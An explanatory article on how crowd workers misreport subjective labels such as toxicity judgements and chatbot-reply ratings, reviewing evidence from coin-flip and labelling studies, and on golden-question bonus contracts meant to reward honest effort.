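# Misreporting by crowd workers on subjective labels, and payment schemes meant to make honesty pay

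## What subjective labels are and why workers can misreport them

In crowd work, a company or researcher (the requester) splits a job into small tasks, posts them online and pays many people to do them separately. Much of this work is labelling, in which a worker looks at an item, such as a photograph, a comment or a chatbot's answer, and picks a category or score for it. The requester uses the labels to train or test software. Requesters find workers on open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, or through contracting firms such as Mercor, Telus and GlobalLogic, which supply workers to the large AI companies.

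A subjective label records the worker's own judgement, and nobody has an independent correct answer to check it against. Labelling whether a picture contains a dog is at one extreme, because there is a right answer, and naming a favourite colour is at the other. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) places a wide range of partly subjective tasks in between.

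Toxicity is a standard example of a subjective label. Platforms want filters that catch abusive comments, so they pay people to label examples and train the filters on the results. The public Civil Comments collection has toxicity labels for 1.8 million news comments. OpenAI used outsourced workers for similar work to make ChatGPT less toxic, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked 109 workers on Mechanical Turk to tag hate speech in tweets aimed at public figures. To get labels for comparison, two of the researchers labelled 14,000 tweets, an expert in anti-discrimination and media law settled their disagreements, and the team kept 140 tweets, 50 of them hateful. They did not treat these expert labels as the truth, because hate speech is so hard to define. The workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes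 all affected how well they matched the experts.

The other, newer case concerns chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers compare or score a model's replies, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies highly. Such ratings are still heavily used. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real users' prompts, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's replies. Under their guide, they judge, among other things, whether a reply is "appropriately warm", which sensible people can disagree about.

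Engineers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth". *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, objects to this idea for subjective tasks. It argues that requesters manufacture ground truth by taking majority votes and dropping dissenters, which discards informative disagreement. The criticism is fair for toxicity, since a majority can easily outvote the people a comment targets. But it also makes bad work harder to identify, because once a requester accepts that any answer may be someone's sincere view, the answer of a worker who never read the comment passes as one more point of view. Anthropic's early RLHF research largely took this approach. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company's researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a small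 number whose work was very poor.

### Five routes to the same label

A worker's signal is what the worker thinks after considering the item. Forming a signal takes effort, since the worker has to read the item, think about it and perhaps look up a slang word. The report is the label the worker submits, and it is all the requester sees. A misreport is a report that does not state the worker's signal, because the worker lied, guessed or copied.

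Imagine a comment under a news story, "Who let her out of the kitchen?", and five workers who all label it "not toxic".

One of them read it, took it for a feeble joke and reported that. Many people would disagree with the label, but it is honest, so it is not a misreport. Drawing on earlier work, Hettiachchi and colleagues trace such disagreement to differences of opinion or to ambiguity in the item or the instructions. Disagreement caused by ambiguity is easy to mistake for a clash of values. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one worker may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable, so that each reports a real opinion about a different thing.

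Another worker reads the comment and forms no opinion, but has to pick a label because the form has no "don't know" button. Survey researchers have studied such answers since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that value-laden labelling also produces such answers. They distinguish these from opinions that people form on the spot, which shift with context but still carry some information. No payment scheme can elicit an opinion that a worker doesn't have, and requesters can make the problem worse by discouraging workers from skipping tasks. In *How Thousands of ‘Overworked, Underpaid’ Humans Train Google’s AI to Seem Smart*, a Guardian investigation, Bansal (2025) reported that Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise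 and to rate the parts they understood. One contractor had to check replies on astrophysics and mathematics despite knowing nothing about either.

A careless worker could have judged the item but did not bother. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a worker who judges each item properly with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. The worker chooses that probability, and the company cannot observe it. Careless answers need not be random, though. Someone who clicks "not toxic" on every comment is just as careless but looks much more consistent than someone who answers at random.

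A fourth worker pasted the comment into a chatbot and submitted the output. This is copying. The worker gets an answer without judging the comment, and several workers may get the same one. Copied labels look better than careless ones because they are consistent, they respond to the comment's content, and two people who copy from the same model will tend to agree.

The last worker found the comment toxic and reported the opposite. This was a lie, but not necessarily a hostile one, since the worker may have guessed that the requester wanted a lenient label. Whether it counts as a misreport depends on what the requester asked. *Discipline and Label* (2024) contrasts asking workers whether they think a statement is hate speech with asking whether it contains features from the requester's checklist. Setting aside a personal opinion is misreporting if the requester asked for that opinion, but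 it is part of the job if the requester asked the worker to follow a checklist.

| Case | Considered the item? | Report states the signal? | Same label if asked again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| No opinion | Yes | There is none to state | Often not |
| Carelessness | No | No | Not if guessing; yes if always clicking one label |
| Copying | No | No | Usually |
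| Deliberate lie | Yes | No | Yes, if the worker lies by a fixed rule |

The last column matters because asking workers the same question twice is the obvious way to check for misreporting. This catches workers who guess, but it also flags those who honestly have no opinion, and it misses workers who copy, lie methodically or always click the same button.

### The worker's choice under flat pay

The simplest arrangement pays a fixed sum per task, whatever the label. Liu and colleagues write the worker's payoff as the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort. The company cannot see the effort. It also cannot judge a worker by the finished model, because the training data mix labels from many people with labels from machines.

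Suppose, with invented figures, that a label pays 15 cents and that reading the comment properly costs the worker 10 cents' worth of time and attention. The worker who reads comes out 5 cents ahead, and the worker who clicks without reading keeps all 15. Only the risk of punishment weighs on the other side. Write *q* for the chance that the requester rejects an unread label, *r* for the chance that the requester rejects an honest one, and *L* for what a rejection costs the worker. Reading is worthwhile only if

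(*q* − *r*) × *L* > cost of effort.

If a rejection costs only 15 cents, *q* must exceed *r* by more than two thirds, which is unrealistic for toxicity labels. If a rejection leads to suspension and $50 in lost earnings, a gap of one in 500 is enough. Nearly all the incentive to read therefore comes from the threat of losing the job, and that threat works only while the requester can tell read labels from unread ones at least slightly better than chance. On a comment that splits honest readers evenly, a worker who judges it and a worker who flips a coin are equally likely to say "toxic". Then *q* equals *r*, and no penalty, however large, makes reading worthwhile. Liu and colleagues warn against test questions with split answers for this reason. Over hundreds of labels, a requester can spot a coin-flipper, who calls far too many harmless comments toxic, but a worker who knows this can guess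 less crudely.

Requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject work that does not satisfy them and refuse to pay for it, and contracting firms dismiss people. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several contractors had been dismissed for copying from AI models, and Mercor told him that it removes anyone it confirms doing so. But reviewers mostly look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and a bare click on "reply A is better" contains no wording to inspect. One internal document also forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable.

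The term *r* deserves as much attention as *q*, because every rejection of honest work lowers the return on reading. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. Some never learned why a task was rejected. The study recruited through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. Still, a worker who cannot tell what triggers a penalty has little reason to think that careful reading prevents it.

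A payment scheme is incentive compatible if a self-interested worker does best by doing what the requester wants. For subjective labels, that means making the effort to form an opinion, called the worker's signal, and then reporting it. Flat pay is tolerable for reporting because a worker who has already formed an opinion neither gains nor loses by stating it. But it gives workers no reason to make the effort, and a worker who makes no effort has no signal to report.

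### Motives and working conditions

The most obvious motive for misreporting is to save time, and working conditions strengthen it. One of the Gemini raters whom Bansal interviewed had her time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate replies of about 500 words each. Another was told at first that quality mattered more than quantity, and two months later to "just get the numbers done". Among the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey who had target times, more than half said that the targets were often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker described getting five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. With a timer like that, an hourly wage works like flat pay per task. These are workers' own accounts, many of them anonymous, and they come from people unhappy enough to talk to a reporter or a union.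 But the pressure they describe is specific, and it pushes both honest workers and cheats to hurry.

Workers also misreport to match what the requester seems to want. Munir and colleagues call this performative alignment, and say the threat of non-payment leads workers, particularly in poorer countries, to suppress their own view of an item and guess at the requester's. Vague criteria and hard targets make the guessing worse, since an accuracy target on a subjective label measures how well workers predict someone else's answer. A GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy against guidance that did not cover the range of replies they saw. A former worker for Outlier, another labelling platform, said its projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective".

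Workers may also misreport to agree with other workers. Output agreement, a scheme that pays a worker whenever their report matches another worker's, rewards whatever label the other worker is likely to choose, even if the first worker disagrees with it. Pressure to agree can also arise without any bonus. When two Gemini raters differed, they had to hold a "consensus meeting". One rater told Bansal that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing answers. If the bullied rater changed the label without changing their mind, the new label is a misreport and is recorded as agreement.

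Finally, some workers care about what the trained model will do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideological motives alongside inattention and strategy, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) defines a truthful scheme as one in which honest feedback earns a worker more influence or payment in the long run than misreporting does. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that Kleine Buening and colleagues have shown that a worker can, in principle, steer an RLHF-trained model by misreporting. Workers can also misreport to sabotage a model. A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.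 In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 36% of workers believed that they were training AI to replace their own jobs, which is a reason for sabotage but not evidence that they commit it.

### A worked example: toxic comments

A small numerical example helps compare payment schemes on equal terms. A requester asks workers to label each of a large number of comments "toxic" or "not toxic". Of these comments, 37.5% are contested and 62.5% are mild. Each worker independently finds a contested comment toxic with probability 0.5 and a mild comment toxic with probability 0.1. Nobody tells the workers which kind each comment is. No comment has a correct label, and all differences between workers' judgments are honest disagreement.

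Take two workers who read the same comment. Both find it toxic with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is contested and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it is mild. Weighting by how common each kind is gives

0.375 × 0.25 + 0.625 × 0.01 = 0.10.

Only the first worker finds it toxic with probability

0.375 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.625 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.15,

and by symmetry the same holds for only the second. Neither does with probability

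0.375 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.625 × (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.60.

| | Second finds it toxic | Second does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First finds it toxic | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| First does not | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Two honest workers therefore disagree on 30% of comments, and a requester would be wrong to treat any of these disagreements as an error.

The table also gives the probability that a peer, meaning another worker who labels the same comment, finds it toxic. A worker who finds the comment toxic should put this probability at 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4, and a worker who does not should put it at 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2. The two differ because a personal reaction is evidence about the comment. Finding it toxic raises the chance that it is a contested one from 37.5% to 75%, and other people are more likely to find contested comments toxic too. But 0.4 is still below one half,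 so a worker who finds a comment toxic should expect the peer to disagree more often than not. A plain bonus for agreeing with an honest peer therefore gives that worker a reason to report the comment as not toxic.

In place of a correct answer, a requester can use that link between one worker's signal and another's. If the two reactions were independent, both workers would find a comment toxic with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, but the actual probability is 0.10. Peer prediction is the general name for scoring a worker's report by its statistical relation to other workers' reports.

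When pay depends on other people's reports, a worker's best report depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a situation in which no worker gains by changing behaviour alone. In a truthful equilibrium, honest reporting is each worker's best choice if the others are honest. In an uninformative equilibrium, all workers ignore the items, for example by always giving the same label. Suppose every worker clicks "not toxic" on every comment under output agreement. Every pair of reports then matches, whereas honest pairs match only 70% of the time. If one worker started reading the comments, they would put in more effort and lose the bonus each time they reported one as toxic.

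## How often crowd workers misreport

It is impossible to tell from a single "not toxic" label whether the worker meant it, so estimates of misreporting are indirect. The best of them rely on knowing the overall distribution of honest reports. In the toxic-comments example, honest workers label 25% of comments as toxic. If a fifth of the workers clicked "not toxic" on everything, the overall share would fall to 20%, and a requester who knew the honest figure could calculate the fraction of workers who did this. A real requester doesn't know the honest figure, so they can't tell from the 20% share alone whether some workers are misreporting or all are honest but harder to offend.

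### Coin flips and dice

Games of chance avoid this problem because probability theory gives the results to expect if everyone reports honestly. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin ten times in private and report the number of heads. Each worker received $1 for a short survey and 10 cents more for every head reported. Median pay on the site was about $2 an hour, so claiming ten heads earned a $1 bonus, equal to about half an hour's pay. About half of the 1,366 workers in the analysis first saw a screen that asked them to swear on their honour to answer truthfully.

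Honest workers would report an average of five heads in ten coin flips. Workers who saw no oath reported an average of 6.33, and 122 of them (17.8%) reported ten heads, which a fair coin produces about once in a thousand tries. Nearly all of those 122 must have lied, although the researchers cannot prove that any particular worker did.

The study also measures shirking, meaning not flipping the coin at all. The researchers had 28 students make ten coin flips as fast as they could. The fastest took 27 seconds, so they counted any worker who answered in under 30 seconds as a shirker. By this measure, 42.6% of the workers who saw no oath shirked. This is a minimum, because slower workers may not have flipped the coin either.

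| Group | Workers | Average heads reported | Share reporting ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath, under 30 seconds | 292 | 6.79 | 29.1% |
| No oath, slower | 392 | 5.98 | 9.4% |
| Oath, under 30 seconds | 273 | 6.49 | 24.1% |
| Oath, slower | 409 | 5.76 | 5.3% |

Shirkers most often reported five or ten heads. Making up a five gains a shirker nothing on average, but it is still a misreport because the worker never saw the flips. Adding the 292 shirkers to the 37 slower workers who claimed ten heads gives 329 out of 684, so at least 48% of the workers in the no-oath group almost certainly misreported. This falls short of the "substantial majority" that Jacquemet and colleagues describe in their abstract as both shirking and lying.

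The oath cut the share of workers claiming ten heads from 17.8% to 12.9% and the average report from 6.33 to 6.06. Shirking fell from 42.6% to 40.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The lack of a clear effect on shirking matters for labelling because flat pay tempts workers to skip the reading more than to lie.

The researchers also tested whether an oath could identify liars. After the flips, they asked the no-oath group to swear that the reported number was true, and promised to pay the same either way. Only 69 workers refused, and 62% of those had claimed ten heads, against 13% of those who swore. Refusing is therefore a fairly good sign of lying, but the oath doesn't reliably identify honest workers, since about 79 of the 122 who claimed ten heads swore to it.

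In a 2011 die-roll study on Mechanical Turk, Suri, Goldstein and Mason found workers about as dishonest as people in laboratories. In the largest review of such games, *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) pooled 565 experiments with about 44,000 choices. After allowing for the type of game and other differences, however, they found that the share of liars was 11 percentage points higher in experiments on Mechanical Turk than in experiments with students. Overall, they estimated that 30% of participants lied in coin-flip games and 52% in die-roll games.

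Those two averages are less reliable than they look. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, re-examined some of the underlying experiments. For die-roll games, Gerlach and colleagues' review estimated the share of liars from the number of people who reported the worst possible outcome. In one experiment with 60 people, about four would get that outcome by chance, but none reported it, so the review counted everybody as a liar. For coin flips, the review counted one team's study as 48 experiments because the team had run three versions in each of 16 countries, offering people a chocolate for reporting the right colour. Counting the study once raises the coin-flip average from 30% to 35%. In their reply, Gerlach and colleagues corrected some coding errors and got averages of 30% for coin flips and 50% for die rolls, but they agreed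 that the averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run.

Gerlach and colleagues prefer to measure how much people inflate their reports rather than count liars. Their measure is the amount by which the average report exceeds the honest average, divided by the largest possible excess. For die-roll games the mean is 30%, which falls when they correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. The same calculation for the no-oath workers of Jacquemet and colleagues gives (6.33 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 27%, so these Mechanical Turk workers inflated their reports about as much as people in die-roll games generally do.

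### Lying to qualify for paid work

Many paid studies admit only people with some characteristic, such as owning a certain product, and take the applicant's word for it. In four studies on Mechanical Turk, Chandler and Paolacci (2017, *Lie for a Dime*) found that a substantial number of workers misstated their demographics or the products they owned to qualify. They warned that when researchers recruit a rare group this way, impostors can give a large proportion of the responses.

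A small rate of lying can spoil a whole dataset when few workers qualify for a study. In an invented example, 1,000 workers answer a screening question, 2% of them qualify, and 5% of the rest lie. The study then admits 20 workers who qualify and 49 who don't, so about seven in ten participants are impostors even though about 95% of the workers told the truth. The same thing can happen when a requester wants toxicity labels from members of a small minority and pays extra for them.

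A randomised experiment outside the crowd-work marketplaces supports the idea that money causes such lies. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania varied the payment for a survey that admitted people according to their flu vaccination status. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports that between 10% and 23% misled the researchers about their eligibility. Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, an account by one of the researchers, says that offering payment increased deception but larger payments did not increase it further.

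These lies are about facts that someone with access to medical or purchase records could check. Workers also tell them before the work starts. A worker who lies about owning a dog to get into a study may still answer its questions sincerely, and an eligible worker may click through without reading them.

### Cheating on labelling tasks

Evidence from labelling itself is scarcer. In *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, Eickhoff and de Vries (2011) ran two jobs on Mechanical Turk and a similar service, CrowdFlower, during 2010. In one, workers judged whether a web page was relevant to a search query. In the other, they judged which ages of children a page suited and answered questions about guiding children's searches. The researchers inspected 2,000 submissions by hand and decided whether each worker had made a proper attempt, based on agreement with reference answers and with other workers,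 time taken, and a trick question. The trick question asked whether the page was in a language other than English, which anyone who had opened the page could answer.

Eickhoff and de Vries judged 38% of workers to be cheating on the relevance task and 2% on the children's task. When they added items with known answers as a check, the figures fell to 29% and 1.5%. They conclude that cheats avoid unfamiliar work that takes thought, which is plausible, and a further test supports it. The 29% came from batches in which workers saw one page with ten different queries. Showing a new page each time, and then a new page and a new query each time, brought the share down to roughly 17%. Admitting only workers from developed countries cut it to about 5%, but work that had taken hours then took almost a week. Raising the required approval rate on past jobs from 95% to 99% made almost no difference.

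But the gap between 38% and 2% may also be partly due to cheating being easier to detect on some tasks than on others. Two of the four signs of cheating are forms of disagreement. A careless worker stands out on a relevance task, where most people give the same answer. When the question is whether a page suits a nine-year-old, honest workers differ, so a careless answer is harder to tell from a sincere one. The measure also misses some cheats on easy tasks, as Eickhoff and de Vries acknowledge, since a worker who calls every page irrelevant will usually be right.

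### Inconsistent ratings of chatbots

Ghafouri and colleagues examined whether workers agreed with themselves in two public collections of RLHF-style ratings. The first, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot replies. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific workers each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues used an AI model to write prompts at every level of harm and chose many borderline ones.

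The same person sometimes gives very different scores to identical or similar text. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one worker gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

How often people appear to contradict themselves depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues took 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). Almost all of those 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies, and only 44 also came from the same AI model. In the 71 pairs with different replies, the two replies can honestly deserve different scores. A robustness check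 in the same paper gives 55% for a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs, but neither percentage is a usable rate of self-contradiction.

The 44 exact repeats are more informative about causes. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of them the person had no opinion, because the content was a greeting or a plain fact that gave no basis for a strong preference. They attributed 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four seemed to reflect confusion or inattention, and one a real but unsettled view. The researchers inferred these causes from the content and the scores without asking anyone, so a worker who clicked at random on "Hello" would also be classified as having no opinion.

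PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the comparison uses seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, and 17% of the paired ratings on those differed by more than 30 points. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, and 8% of the paired ratings put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points. In total, 78 of the 673 paired ratings (12%) were strongly inconsistent. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that judgement can be debatable. In a pair about a reactor, one prompt asks for steps to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Workers rated the second 15 points lower on average, so many of them may have seen a real difference.

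As their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent workers flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points. Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the workers, who rate prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Dropping one half moves the overall mean by only half that gap, about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, they simulated panels of five workers. Panels from the more consistent half disagreed with panels from the full group on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Some flips would also occur if a requester dropped half the workers at random, because many of the prompts are borderline.

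The measure of consistency behind these results is also open to question. For each worker and theme, such as child harm, it divides the spread of the worker's ratings within the theme by the spread expected in a random set of that worker's ratings. A low ratio counts as consistent. But a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a worker who gives nearly the same high score to everything that mentions children counts as more consistent than one who carefully separates the mild prompts from the severe ones. The finding that "consistent" workers are stricter may partly mean that some people judge by topic.

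Even a perfect measure of inconsistency would not count misreports, because it would flag workers who have no opinion and miss those who copy or lie by a fixed rule. A worker can also honestly give the same item two different scores, because they noticed something new the second time or became stricter after seeing worse examples. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot explain all inconsistency, because some remains among workers who pass attention checks. They also found that inconsistency varied continuously across workers, with no separate cluster of bad ones, so a requester who wanted to remove a few offenders would have no obvious cutoff. Workers' age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

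### Copying from AI models, and sabotage

The most quoted estimate of AI use by crowd workers comes from the months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The estimate is now old, and summarising is a task that chatbots do well and people find tedious. Choosing between two labels is so quick that a worker may save little time by using a chatbot, though it could save more time when the task is to compare two long chatbot replies.

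More recent evidence comes from interviews. For a September 2026 report on dismissed OpenAI contractors, Cox spoke to three people on projects that can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One said of AI use that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another said that reviewers post suspicious submissions in Slack channels to ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. A contractor who had lost the job for using AI showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox that they felt no joy in the work and had "just needed a little boost".

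This evidence doesn't give a rate. "Tons" out of thousands could be 1% or 20%, and reviewers post the submissions that already look suspicious. The dismissals also cover only the people whom reviewers caught, mostly through their written critiques. The dismissals do show that copying persists where contracts forbid it and workers know they can be fired for it. A flat ban enforced by dismissal is about as strong as conventional deterrents get, so the incentive to copy must be considerable.

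There is even less evidence about deliberate sabotage. The only evidence is an anonymous contractor's admission to Cox, which doesn't show how often sabotage happens.

### What the figures bound

These studies suggest that misreporting is common, but that most workers do not report whatever pays best. When nobody could check, about half of a large Mechanical Turk sample skipped the task or told an implausible lie, and on a dull labelling task two researchers judged more than a third of the workers to be cheating. But more than four in five of the coin-flippers in the no-oath group did not claim the maximum bonus, though they could have had it for nothing. In PluriHarms, the content of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in individual ratings, which could not happen if nearly everyone ignored the prompts. Workers' traits alone explained only about 2%. Much of the rest must be personal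 opinion, carelessness and passing mood, but researchers cannot separate these using single ratings.

The figures vary widely between those extremes, and none is an estimate of how many toxicity labels or chatbot comparisons are misreports. The coin-flip figures are the most rigorous, but there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to opinions. Gerlach and colleagues found that the amount of lying varied greatly with the set-up. Hertwig, a co-author of the review, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* that dishonesty "interacts systematically with the environmental conditions".

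Some differences between the coin game and opinion labeling suggest that workers misreport opinions less. The coin game paid for lies in one direction, while a flat fee for a toxicity label is the same whatever label the worker gives. Jacquemet and colleagues also speculate that workers may have seen the coin flip as a slow way to generate a random number, whereas survey answers might seem to matter. This fits their finding that workers who took the oath spent about 30 seconds longer on the rest of the survey but no extra time on the coin flip. Contractors with a steady job also have more to lose than someone doing a one-off task for a dollar.

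Other differences suggest that people misreport more when labeling than in coin-flip experiments. Gerlach and colleagues found that participants claimed less when a top score was implausible, and that fewer of them lied when the experimenter could trace individual answers. A "not toxic" label never looks implausible the way ten heads in a row does, and no requester can check it against what the worker thought. Someone who sees four heads and reports eight also knows the report is false, while a worker with a faint sense that a comment is nasty can ignore it without feeling that they have lied.

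The coin game's figures for shirking probably apply to comment labeling better than its figures for lying, because workers can save time by not reading the comments, just as they could by not flipping the coin. The figures for lying become more relevant when a requester pays a bonus that depends on the label, because some labels then earn more than others, as heads did in the game.

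## Test questions, repeated questions and bonus contracts

A requester who cannot check a worker's label on a contested comment can still check the same worker on easier ones. A golden question is an item with a known or near-certain answer, mixed in with the ordinary items. A cruder attention check tells the worker which button to press, and catches people who did not read it. Large labelling projects rely on such tests. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected chatbot preferences, 9.4% of the tasks in the workers' training phase were attention tests, and the researchers removed more than 350 workers who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. Academic practice is laxer. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use people to evaluate machine-written text, found that only 6% of papers reported filtering their data with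 attention checks or similar steps.

### Choosing golden questions

In the coin-flip model of Liu and colleagues, θ is the probability that a worker judges an item properly. Suppose that a share *p* of attentive workers would choose the more popular answer to a golden question. A given worker then chooses it with probability

θ × *p* + (1 − θ) × 0.5.

If 95% of attentive workers choose the same answer, the expected rate is 0.95 for a worker with θ = 1 and 0.50 for a worker with θ = 0. If only 60% do, the rates are 0.60 and 0.50, which are hard to tell apart because of chance variation. With 20 golden questions, the requester's estimate of θ for a fully attentive worker has a standard error of about 0.11 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second, which is larger than the whole range from 0 to 1. Matching the precision of the first case would take about 100 times as many questions.

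The golden questions also can't all have the same expected answer. In the toxic-comments example, honest workers call a mild comment "not toxic" 90% of the time. If all the golden questions were mild comments, a worker who clicked "not toxic" on everything would get a perfect score and beat the honest workers. The requester also needs comments that nearly everyone finds toxic. The example contains none, so the requester would have to find them elsewhere, and they might look out of place.

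It matters if golden questions look out of place, because a worker who can recognise them can save all their effort for them. Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, note that golden questions leak easily when a requester reuses them for every worker. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) shows how much damage a similar weakness did to ratings of compressed video on Mechanical Turk. After testing 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously before, the researchers recommended golden questions whose answers workers could not find in the file's metadata. The new set rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the remaining workers passed a second, hidden set 97.5% of the time. With the old golden questions, the average rating for lightly compressed video was −1.9, meaning clearly worse than the original. That was no better than the −1.6 obtained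 without any golden questions. With the new ones, the average was −0.1, in line with the theory that viewers cannot see the difference.

To find golden questions for chatbot comparisons, Liu and colleagues use a reward model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one reply to the other. The requester keeps the pairs whose probability is closest to 0 or 1. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched over 90% of the recorded labels among the 10% of pairs with the most extreme probabilities. They suggest that human experts then remove any doubtful pairs from those kept.

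### The bonus contract

The payment scheme that Liu and colleagues analyse has four steps:

1. The requester announces a base payment, a bonus and a pass mark for θ, and mixes *n* golden questions into the work.
2. The worker, knowing these terms, decides how much attention to pay, which sets θ.
3. The requester estimates θ by maximum likelihood, meaning that they take the value of θ that makes the worker's answers to the golden questions most probable.
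4. The worker receives the base payment, plus the bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it cannot see. The benchmark is a requester who can see θ and pays for exactly the level of attention they want. A requester who sees only test results does worse, because a conscientious worker sometimes fails through bad luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants extra pay for that risk. More golden questions make such failures rarer, so the requester's loss relative to the benchmark shrinks as *n* grows.

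The requester's loss falls surprisingly slowly as the number of golden questions, *n*, increases. Liu and colleagues prove that it falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so going from 100 golden questions to 400 cuts it by a little over half. By contrast, if a worker's θ were fixed at some level above the pass mark, the chance of failing would fall exponentially with *n*.

The reason is that the worker responds to the test. When a longer test makes passing almost certain, some of the worker's attention is wasted, so the worker eases off towards the pass mark. Their proof starts with a simple case in which each golden question measures θ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Let *x* be the worker's margin above the pass mark, counted in standard errors of the estimate, and let φ be the bell curve. The worker stops adding effort at the point where

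bonus × √*n* × φ(*x*) = marginal cost of effort.

As *n* grows, φ(*x*) has to shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so *x* grows only about as fast as √(log *n*). The chance of missing the bonus is roughly φ(*x*)/*x*, so it shrinks about as fast as 1/√(*n* log *n*).

Suppose the bonus is 2.5 times the marginal cost of effort. With 100 golden questions, the worker keeps a margin of 0.21 above the pass mark and misses the bonus 1.6% of the time. With 400 questions, the worker reduces the margin to 0.12 and misses the bonus 0.7% of the time. If they had kept the margin at 0.21, they would miss it only about once in 110,000 times.

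The slow rate depends on workers being able to reduce their effort by any amount, however small, and on the contract having a pass mark. *How Humans Help LLMs*, an earlier paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), contrasts this rate with the exponential rate that Frick and colleagues found for workers who choose among a few fixed levels of effort. A worker who can only be careful or careless cannot ease off slightly. The same paper shows that paying a rate per passed question, with no pass mark, makes the loss fall in proportion to 1/*n*, and that no other contract has a faster rate. A pass mark, however, gives the requester clearer control over the worker's effort.

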